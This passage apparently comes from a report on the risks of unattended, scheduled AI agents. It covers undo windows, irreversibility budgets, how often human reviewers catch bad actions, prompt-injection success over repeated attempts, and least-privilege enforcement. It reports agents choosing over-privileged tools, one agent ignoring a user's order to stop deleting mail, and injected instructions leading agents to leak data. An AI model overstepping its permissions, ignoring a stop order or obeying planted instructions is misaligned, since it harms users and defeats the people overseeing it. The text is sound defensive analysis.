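An undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the old values are deleted. Suppose the company keeps old values for 48 hours, the agent runs at 2 a.m. from Tuesday to Saturday, and a salesperson checks its work every Monday at 9 a.m. By then, even Saturday's run is 55 hours old, so the company can no longer undo any of the five runs.

The undo period must therefore exceed the longest exposure window plus the time staff need to investigate and repair the damage. That window may be much longer than usual. If a public holiday cancels one Monday check, the oldest unchecked run will be 319 hours old at the next. With two days to investigate, the total is 367 hours, or just over 15 days. A two-week undo period would be too short in that case, whereas a 30-day period would leave some room.

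Even that assumes the check finds the mistake. If 15 of a night's 150 records are wrong and staff check 30 at random, they have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong record. If only one record is wrong, the chance is 20 percent. A mistake that the check misses may surface only when a customer complains. The agent is allowed to set follow-up dates up to 180 days ahead, so a customer who expected a call next week could wait half a year before anyone notices the error.

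For this reason, the company should keep the history of these two fields for longer than 180 days. A year's worth is about 39,000 short rows, which take up very little storage. Snapshots of the entire database take far more space, so the company might keep those for only a month.

Undoing a write gets harder over time, even within a long undo period. Patil and colleagues warned in 2024 that when feedback comes late, more work builds up on top of the error. After three months, many of the affected records will have changed again, so the conditional update will skip them and leave them for staff to sort out.

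### Repairing what nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state exists, whoever performs the undo already has the right to write it back, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. A wrong date that staff correct before anyone relies on it can meet all three. Even good backups can't fully reverse sent emails, payments or data leaks, because these fail the third condition.

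The company can often still take a compensating action, which offsets the harm without erasing the original action. Since 1987, database researchers have called a series of steps a "saga" if each step has a compensating action.

| Agent's mistake | Best available repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong follow-up date, found before anyone used it | Restore the old date | Nothing |
| Credit note to the wrong customer | Cancel it or add the amount to the next invoice | Staff time, and a loss if the customer has left |
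| Valid order cancelled | Place the order again | A delay, and perhaps a higher price |
| Wrong information in an email | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on it |
| Contact details sent to an outsider | Warn the people affected | The outsider still has the data |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agent actions in a similar way: those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can't even be compensated for. Once an agent has taken an action of the third type, some loss is unavoidable, and a better model cannot remove it. This follows from the definitions, so the practical difficulty is assigning each action to the right category. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools. When Sufi, with help from an AI system, rated 148 of them again, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67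 of the other 73 were more pessimistic. A product's "undo" button is therefore weak evidence that an action is reversible, and the company should try the undo on test records before relying on it.

Compensating actions can also go wrong. If a program requests a refund, loses the connection before the reply arrives, and tries again, the customer may receive two refunds. Mraz and colleagues recommend attaching to each request a key derived from the task's identifier, so the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats.

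### Limiting the total that recovery cannot reach

Each compensated mistake still leaves some loss, and these losses can add up across many runs or agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose limiting the total loss over a given period. Before an action runs, a trusted program outside the agent estimates the loss that would remain after every available recovery, setting the estimate high enough that the real loss should exceed it in only 5 percent of cases. If the estimate would push the running total over the limit, the program refuses the action or refers it to a person.

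Suppose the company's agent could issue both credit notes and bank refunds of $50. Staff can usually cancel a credit note before the customer uses it, so the program might count each one as $10 against a nightly budget of $100. Money in a customer's bank account is harder to recover, so a refund might count as $40. The agent could then issue either ten credit notes or two refunds a night, although both are for $50.

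Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. With only individual limits, the company exceeded its risk limit in all 300 simulations, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget, the company never exceeded its limit, but only 14 percent of the purchases prompted by the alert went through.

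These results depend on accurate charges. With charges at half the correct level, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of simulations. When the event that caused the rush also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75 to 25 percent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent. A shared event can thus make many agents act at once while making their mistakes harder to reverse.

The idea has precedents. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) uses the same name for a cap on irreversible actions by military agents, with a commander's authorisation required for any beyond it. Parkinson and colleagues trace budgets for risky access to a 2004 proposal to use tokens to ration people's access to classified documents. A company with one nightly agent may need only its existing $500 cap on unreviewed credit notes. A shared budget is more useful when several agents can spend money in response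 to the same event.

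## How much risk does the missing supervisor add?

Suppose the company ran its agent at 2 p.m. with a salesperson watching, instead of at 2 a.m. The prompt, model and permissions would stay the same, but the salesperson could refuse a write before it took effect or stop the agent partway through the inbox. If the agent couldn't tell which of two subsidiaries had sent an email, it could ask the salesperson. The exposure window might also shrink from days to minutes.

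How much safety the company loses by running the agent alone at night depends on how well the salesperson would have reviewed its changes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person sees the wrong evidence or steps in after the change that matters. A salesperson who approves everything provides little more control than that.

### Risk over a year of runs

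Each run brings a new chance of error or attack. Let p be the chance that a run makes a harmful write, c the chance that a supervisor stops that write in time, and n the number of runs. One run does uncaught harm with probability p(1 − c). If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one uncaught harmful write is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n

If each run has a 0.5 percent chance of making a harmful write (an invented figure), then over 250 runs, about a year of weeknights, an unsupervised agent has a 71 percent chance of making at least one that nobody catches. A supervisor who stops 60 percent of harmful writes lowers that chance to 39 percent and reduces the expected number of uncaught harmful writes from 1.25 a year to 0.5.

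A rate as low as 0.5 percent per run suits only rare, serious events, such as cancelling a valid order. Ordinary slips are probably more common. If the agent misread one email in 1,000, it would make about 37 mistakes in a year. Even the supervisor would miss some of them, so the useful measure for slips is how many go uncaught.

#### Why the runs are not independent

The agent starts every night from the same saved prompt, usually with the same model, and reads mail from many of the same customers. If an ambiguity in the prompt causes a bad write on Monday, it will probably cause more on later nights.

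Suppose nine in ten saved prompts never cause a harmful write, while one in ten contains an ambiguity that causes a harmful write in 5 percent of runs. The average is still 0.5 percent per run. But a company that doesn't know which kind of prompt it has faces a 10 percent chance of at least one harmful write in a year, not the 71 percent the formula gives. If its prompt is the ambiguous one, it can expect about a dozen. In this example, the formula overstates the chance of any harmful write and doesn't show how many an ambiguous prompt would cause.

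Errors within a single run can also be related, and a person can react to the early ones. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded programming session in which an agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected source code that contained the step. Someone who saw the failed read could have checked the agent's later claims more closely. In an unattended run, nobody would see the failed read until they opened the transcript in the morning.

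The formula also uses the same p with and without a supervisor. If the supervisor's answers prevent some mistakes before the agent proposes them, p falls too. With p at 0.4 percent and c still at 60 percent, the yearly chance would be 33 percent.

### How often people stop overreach

The 60 percent in the example is close to a measured value. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's goals required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip budget or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

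Yan compared three permission designs. In the simplest, 34 participants approved or denied every action. They let through 96 of the 238 overreach actions they saw (40.3 percent) and stopped the rest.

Participants' approval depended heavily on the action. Only 21 percent let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, while 88 percent let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Many people would welcome that call even though they hadn't asked for it. If the call is excluded, the share of overreach that participants let through drops to 32 percent. Approving overreach is therefore not always a mistake, and c may be higher than 60 percent for actions that people would regret.

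For a second group of 44 participants, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participants. They approved 46.1 percent of the overreach actions. The model removed almost half the prompts, but there is no sign that participants judged the remaining ones more strictly.

#### Rules that say "ask"

The last 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask". When the agent then asked permission for actions that overreached, they said yes two-thirds of the time, and this group let through more overreach than the people who had to review every action.

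An unattended run doesn't have that middle option, because nobody is there to ask. We can use Yan's counts to work out what would have happened if a scheduled agent had applied the same rules and treated every "ask" as a yes or a no.

| How the run treats "ask" | Overreach carried out | Required actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| As "allow" | 214 of 245 (87%) | 374 of 385 (97%) |
| As "never" | 15 of 245 (6%) | 192 of 385 (50%) |

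Neither result would satisfy an owner. The rules were too broad to separate the required purchases from the unwanted ones, so the participants had left that decision for later. An owner who schedules an agent has to make the decision in advance by writing narrower rules, or have the agent hold doubtful actions for review in the morning.

Breadth doesn't explain every "ask", though. All the private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so choosing "never" wouldn't have blocked anything the task needed, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They didn't know what the agent would request, and neither does an owner writing a prompt for next month's runs.

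Yan's participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day with no real money or data at stake. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, a far higher share than a working agent should produce. Frequent bad requests may have kept people alert, while the lack of consequences may have made them more relaxed. Yan also recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but that group's result was similar without them.

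### What a high approval rate can hide

Supporters of automated review rely on an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97 percent. Neither rate alone is enough to conclude that users are careless. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 93 percent, but so does a careless user who refuses seven at random. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

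In Anthropic's comparison, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3 percent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests inattention to the individual requests, but it doesn't measure how well users spot danger, because they also reject plans when they prefer another approach.

A test with planted commands comes much closer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) stopped the command. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's 89 percent figure, described earlier, comes from the same commands.

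The testers worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a salesperson whose customers are in the database. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Willison still accepts the general conclusion that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't act safely.

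Several differences between the two experiments could explain the large gap between 13.6 and 60 percent. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Add $12 travel insurance" and saw a bad request about every third action. Anthropic's participants read commands and saw one bad request in a whole session. A nightly business agent describes its actions in plain language, as in Yan's study, but seldom does something badly wrong, as in Anthropic's.

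If a fault recurs every night, a supervisor who catches each bad run with a probability of 60 percent lets through fewer than one, on average, before catching the fault. At the low figure of 13.6 percent, the average is more than six. The company's weekly check, if it is thorough, lets through no more than five, so it can stop the fault sooner than an inattentive supervisor who checks every night.

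Users who are present don't always supervise the agent. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. About 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. When those users move a job to a nightly schedule, they lose the chance to interrupt it, but they were already approving few of its actions.

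### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers do better when they can see the workflow an action would complete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

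Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe proposals. Twenty people used each of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
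| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from that statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. This isn't labeled as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The summary's advantage over the log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either display approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and a reviewer who knows that bad proposals are common has good reason to be suspicious. Still, it is hard to treat c as a fixed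 property of people, because similar volunteers stopped 45 percent of unsafe proposals with one screen and 76 percent with another.

For the nightly agent, this favours reviewing changes in the morning queue over having a person watch live but see only "update customer 18,234". The queue shows the old value, the new value and the customer's email, and the staff member can spend 30 seconds on each change without holding up the run.

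#### What practitioners report

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle an agent's requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

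These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share of people who have grown less careful is higher. In the same survey, 76.6 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. If they do, an overall approval rate makes supervision of writes look worse than it is, because the rate includes many harmless reads. However, that extra care may not last with a nightly agent that requests 300 near-identical writes, since familiarity was the main reason people gave for paying less attention.

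#### The measured values in the formula

The next table puts the measured catch rates into the formula, with the same invented p of 0.5 percent and 250 independent runs.

| Supervisor | Share of bad actions stopped | Chance of an uncaught harmful write in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 71% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 70% |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 66% |
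| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | 45.0% | 50% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.7% | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, combined-effect display | 75.8% | 26% |

Depending on the row of the table, a missing supervisor adds between 1 and 45 percentage points of yearly risk. None of these experiments involved people doing their own jobs with their own company's data, so the company can't assume that any particular row applies to it. Based on the table, though, having a tired person click through prompts is a poor reason to think a daytime run is safe.

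### Interruptions and unanswered questions

Supervisors do more than approve an agent's actions. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by watching and intervening instead of approving each step. It adds that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention.

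If Anthropic is right that experienced users oversee an agent mainly by interrupting it, an unattended run removes their main form of oversight. But many interruptions have nothing to do with harm. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic didn't measure how much damage the interruptions prevented.

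Interrupting an agent can also fail. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

#### When nobody can answer

Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Of Claude's stops, 35 percent were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 percent to clarify a vague request, and 12 percent to ask for missing credentials or access.

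An owner can settle some of these questions before the first run by specifying the approach in the saved prompt and testing the agent's access. Vague emails that arrive later are harder to plan for. If a customer writes "same as last time, please", a salesperson could explain what that means, but an unattended agent has to guess unless it has another option. The company can provide one by adding "leave for a person" as a fourth permitted answer alongside the three statuses. Anthropic's figures on questions come from interactive sessions, so they don't show how often an agent guesses wrongly when nobody can reply.

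#### How many actions have a person nearby

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share with a person involved fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones.

The 73 percent is an upper bound on the share of calls that appeared to have a person involved. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved but sometimes found one where there was none. At least 27 percent of the calls therefore had no apparent human supervision, though a customer might review the results later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

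The 0.8 percent of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in the sample. The share among writes alone must be higher, because the other 99.2 percent includes searches and reads that change nothing. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, all of them involved Claude models, and Anthropic couldn't distinguish real transactions from simulated ones. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, before many of the current products existed.

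### Repeated attempts at prompt injection

An attacker who fails on Monday can send another email on Tuesday. For a scheduled agent, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds therefore matters more than the chance that a single attempt does.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results on a prompt-injection benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of single attempts and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. The choice of model can thus change the risk from prompt injection tenfold, with or without a supervisor.

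Older results cover more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. According to VentureBeat, when Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent with 200. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1 percent.

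These series also allow a check on independence, by comparing the measured rate with the one that the single-attempt rate would imply.

| Model | Single attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, on screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

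In each case, repeated attempts raised the attacker's chance of success by less than they would have if the attempts were independent. This is probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and quickly succeed in others. If Opus 5's 0.2 percent risk applied independently on each of 250 nights, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be 39 percent. That is probably too high for the kind of attacker in the benchmark, but no published Opus 5 figure covers enough attempts to replace it.

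The type of task matters as much as the number of attempts. In a constrained programming environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Neither test exactly matches an agent that reads supplier emails and updates a database. VentureBeat reviewed four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rates grow with repeated attempts, so owners also have little to compare.

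A supervisor could refuse the write that results from an attack, and the experiments on approval give some idea of how often that happens. A supervisor could also notice a failed attempt and block the sender, which ends that series of attempts. At night, a failed injection may leave no sign outside the transcript, so the attacker can keep trying. The benchmarks don't measure how often a person would notice a failed attempt. A program could do part of this job by alerting staff and holding the sender's later emails whenever the agent proposes a forbidden change.

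### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the damage from the same business task run with and without human supervisors. The effect of human approval is the best measured, though mostly in simulations. Researchers have counted interruptions and questions, but have not measured how much harm they prevented. The added harm from a longer exposure window still has to be calculated.

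*ReplayRCA* (2026) comes nearest to measuring this risk. It replays agent runs, some involving refunds and emails, with a live supervisor that can intervene, and subtracts a penalty for interruptions from the damage prevented. Over 87 runs, the two best supervisors achieved net reductions of 29.1 and 27.5 points, too close to rank. They also reasoned at greater length at each checkpoint than the others. All the supervisors were language models, so the result supports having a model watch overnight runs but doesn't show what a person would add.

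Other researchers have compared supervised and autonomous agents on task completion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with people who could step in than they did alone. A higher completion rate may well go with fewer bad writes, but an agent can finish its task and still wrongly delete a record.

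Anthropic's evidence from real use points in the other direction. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, and a model graded them. The comparison doesn't cover runs with neither a person nor a classifier.

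*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to oversee agents while they run, because checking outputs afterwards misses errors and testing in advance can't cover every sequence of actions. This argument is strong for long, open-ended jobs, and it applies fully to any write that triggers a payment or an email overnight. It applies less to an agent that produces one status and one date per email, since a reviewer can compare both with the original message the next morning.

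The company could measure part of the gap. For a month, it could hold every proposal in the staging area, let staff decide on each one, and record what the agent would have written without them. That would reveal common misreadings but not rare disasters. If 22 nights passed without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent per night, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.5 percent would take about 600 clean nights, or more than two years of weeknights. The reviewers' catch rate is easier to estimate. The company can add a few dozen wrong proposals to the queue, count how many staff catch, and remove any they approve before those reach a live record.

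## Can permissions be tight and still let the job finish?

Owners rarely keep a limit that repeatedly stops the job. If the nightly agent fails whenever a customer asks for something slightly unusual, somebody will eventually give it a broader login, which removes the protection.

Some researchers conclude that agents need permissions that change as they work. An agent often learns what a task requires only from the material it reads, so a fixed set of permissions is either too narrow to finish some tasks or too broad for most of them. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan objects that an agent with one static set of credentials has access during every task to every tool its role might need. Noyan proposes a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that estimates what the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations.

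The opposing view is that permissions are easy to tighten for a scheduled task. Its prompt is the same every night, so the company can watch the agent do the job for a few weeks, record which permissions it uses, and remove the rest before it runs unattended.

### How much excess permission is normal

Automated jobs usually hold far more permissions than they use. Parkinson and colleagues, who favour permissions that can change, cite a 2022 count of 447,000 workflows on GitHub's automation service. Of these, 99.8 percent were classed as over-privileged because they had read-write instead of read-only access to their repository. They also cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions.

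These figures don't show that narrower permissions would have broken the jobs. Many GitHub users seem never to have tried them. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that 71.2 percent of the workflows in its sample declare no permissions, and so get the default, and that 96.3 percent set no time limit on their jobs.

Working out the right permissions takes effort even for programs whose steps never change. *Granite* (2025) estimates what permissions 12,915 GitHub jobs need by looking up each step's requirements in a public catalogue. Even with the more complete of two catalogues, the estimate left out 22.3 percent of the jobs.

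*SkillScope* (2026) reports that 6,590 of 68,312 AI agent skills (9.6 percent) were over-privileged. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. The share is lower than on GitHub at least partly because *SkillScope* counts actions that go beyond the user's task, while the GitHub count is based on the access a workflow holds, whether or not it uses it. Neither figure covers scheduled agents in business software.

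### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

Given a choice, many agents use more authority than the task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 invented scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the tools can complete the task alone, but three carry far more authority than the others. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel system. The other three write directly to the database, force the change from an administrator's console, or alter every company directory with master credentials.

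The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns to finish. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of cases. Rates ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

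Errors caused much of the escalation. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 cases, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. A brief database outage at 2 a.m. could therefore lead an agent to use an administrator's tool that it would not otherwise have used.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After a small Qwen model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed at these choices worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0 percent.

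The results show that many agents use broad authority when they have it. They don't support the claim that agents need it, because the ordinary tools always suffice in these scenarios. Real tool lists may be harder to judge than the ones tested, since human reviewers discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which tools were more powerful.

#### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models in October 2026. In some runs, each tool had a label giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In some, the prompt told the agent to use the least powerful tool that would do the job and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table compares runs without the labels or the instruction to runs with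 both.

| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

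Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. With labels, the share of cases in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool prematurely fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share in which it used one after trying all three ordinary tools rose by 15.1 points. A second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead tended to give up too early. With neither labels nor the instruction, it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, and stopped to report the failure. The instruction alone raised completion to 32.0 percent. Claude's permissions were sufficient throughout, and it only needed to try again. In a scheduled job, ordinary code can handle those retries without passing the error to the model.

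None of these tests included the newest models. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels but tested only its predecessor.

### Tests of enforced limits

Labels and instructions leave the choice to the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead enforces limits with a program that checks each call's tool name and input values against a set of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the nightly agent, a rule could allow the update tool only when the new status is one of the three permitted values. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more.

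The paper's main example shows why some tasks need permissions that change as the agent works. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent needs permission only to find that email. One item on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the agent also needs permission to read other mail and post to Slack. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Both the legitimate request and the attack arrive by email and require new permissions.

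Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether new rules allow calls that the old ones blocked. Progent applies narrower rules automatically and holds broader ones for approval. In the tests, 6 percent of the changes broadened the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on two public sets of simulated tasks and attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten agent scenarios. To imitate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically.

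| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. With other models, completion stayed the same or fell slightly. The GPT-4o results are now old, and attack success dropped so much in large part because that model was easy to fool. The lower rows are more informative because those models already resisted most attacks, and Progent still stopped more than 90 percent of the attacks that got past them.

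Another defence removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through, because it couldn't allow some uses of a tool and block others. Finer rules can therefore help a job finish.

#### Fixed and changing rules

Shi and colleagues also found that automatically approving expansions of the rules gave better task completion and better security than keeping the rules fixed for the whole run. Of the automatic settings, refusing every expansion while still narrowing the rules gave the best protection. Human review of every expansion cut successful attacks to zero.

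This is the best experimental support for permissions that change, but the requests tested were varied and one-off, and a model had to guess the right rules for each from a single message. The nightly agent gets the same request every night, and no email can give it a legitimate reason to do a new kind of work. A scheduled agent that had to carry out whatever Alice put on her list would need expanding rules as much as a supervised one would. Whether fixed permissions suit a job depends less on whether the job is scheduled than on whether the incoming material can add new kinds of action.

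#### Newer designs

Several designs from 2026 have even better reported results. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that labels each agent, tool and data source and blocks forbidden paths between them. They report that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second attack benchmark, InjecAgent. In separate tests on ordinary work, agents completed as many tasks with the system as without it, whereas an older system that isolates tools from one another lowered task success by up to 34 percent. Ji, Wu and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, which conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues.

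In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide a risky tool until a trusted source confirms that the agent is allowed to use it. For example, the tool for sending email appears only after a check on the recipient. On their own benchmark, this stopped every injected call to a hidden tool, and tasks that needed authorisation still finished. They saw the same pattern with seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.6. The protection failed when a hidden instruction could forge the confirmation, and it doesn't stop the agent from passing wrong values to a tool it is allowed to use.

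*Beyond OAuth* (2026) ties permission to an exact operation and its values, such as a payment of one amount to one account. It reports that the method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call on AgentDojo and in a deployment of the agent OpenClaw. Surapani and colleagues caution that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request broader permission than the user intended.

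In each case, the system's designers ran the tests. Other defences with near-zero attack success rates have failed once attackers adapted to them, as the tests of 12 published defences showed. Attackers cannot use persuasion to get past a fixed rule, but they can still look for ways to do harm with the calls it permits. Surapani and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege systems. They want studies to report wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

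Companies can't assume their software already makes such checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit and found that by default they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call with its specific values.

#### When two sets of permissions are equally small

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) derives limits from a hierarchy in which broad permissions include narrower ones. For example, permission to manage messages in an email service might include permission to read them. MiniScope groups tool calls under these permissions and calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the user's task.

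More than one minimal set of permissions may let the job finish. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope chooses by assigning costs to permissions but does not discuss whether the answer is unique. Suppose the nightly agent has to alert a salesperson and could either post in a Slack channel or add a calendar entry. Either permission would be enough, and neither includes the other. The better choice depends on who can read the channel and the calendar, which the permission hierarchy doesn't record.

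### Elastic least privilege

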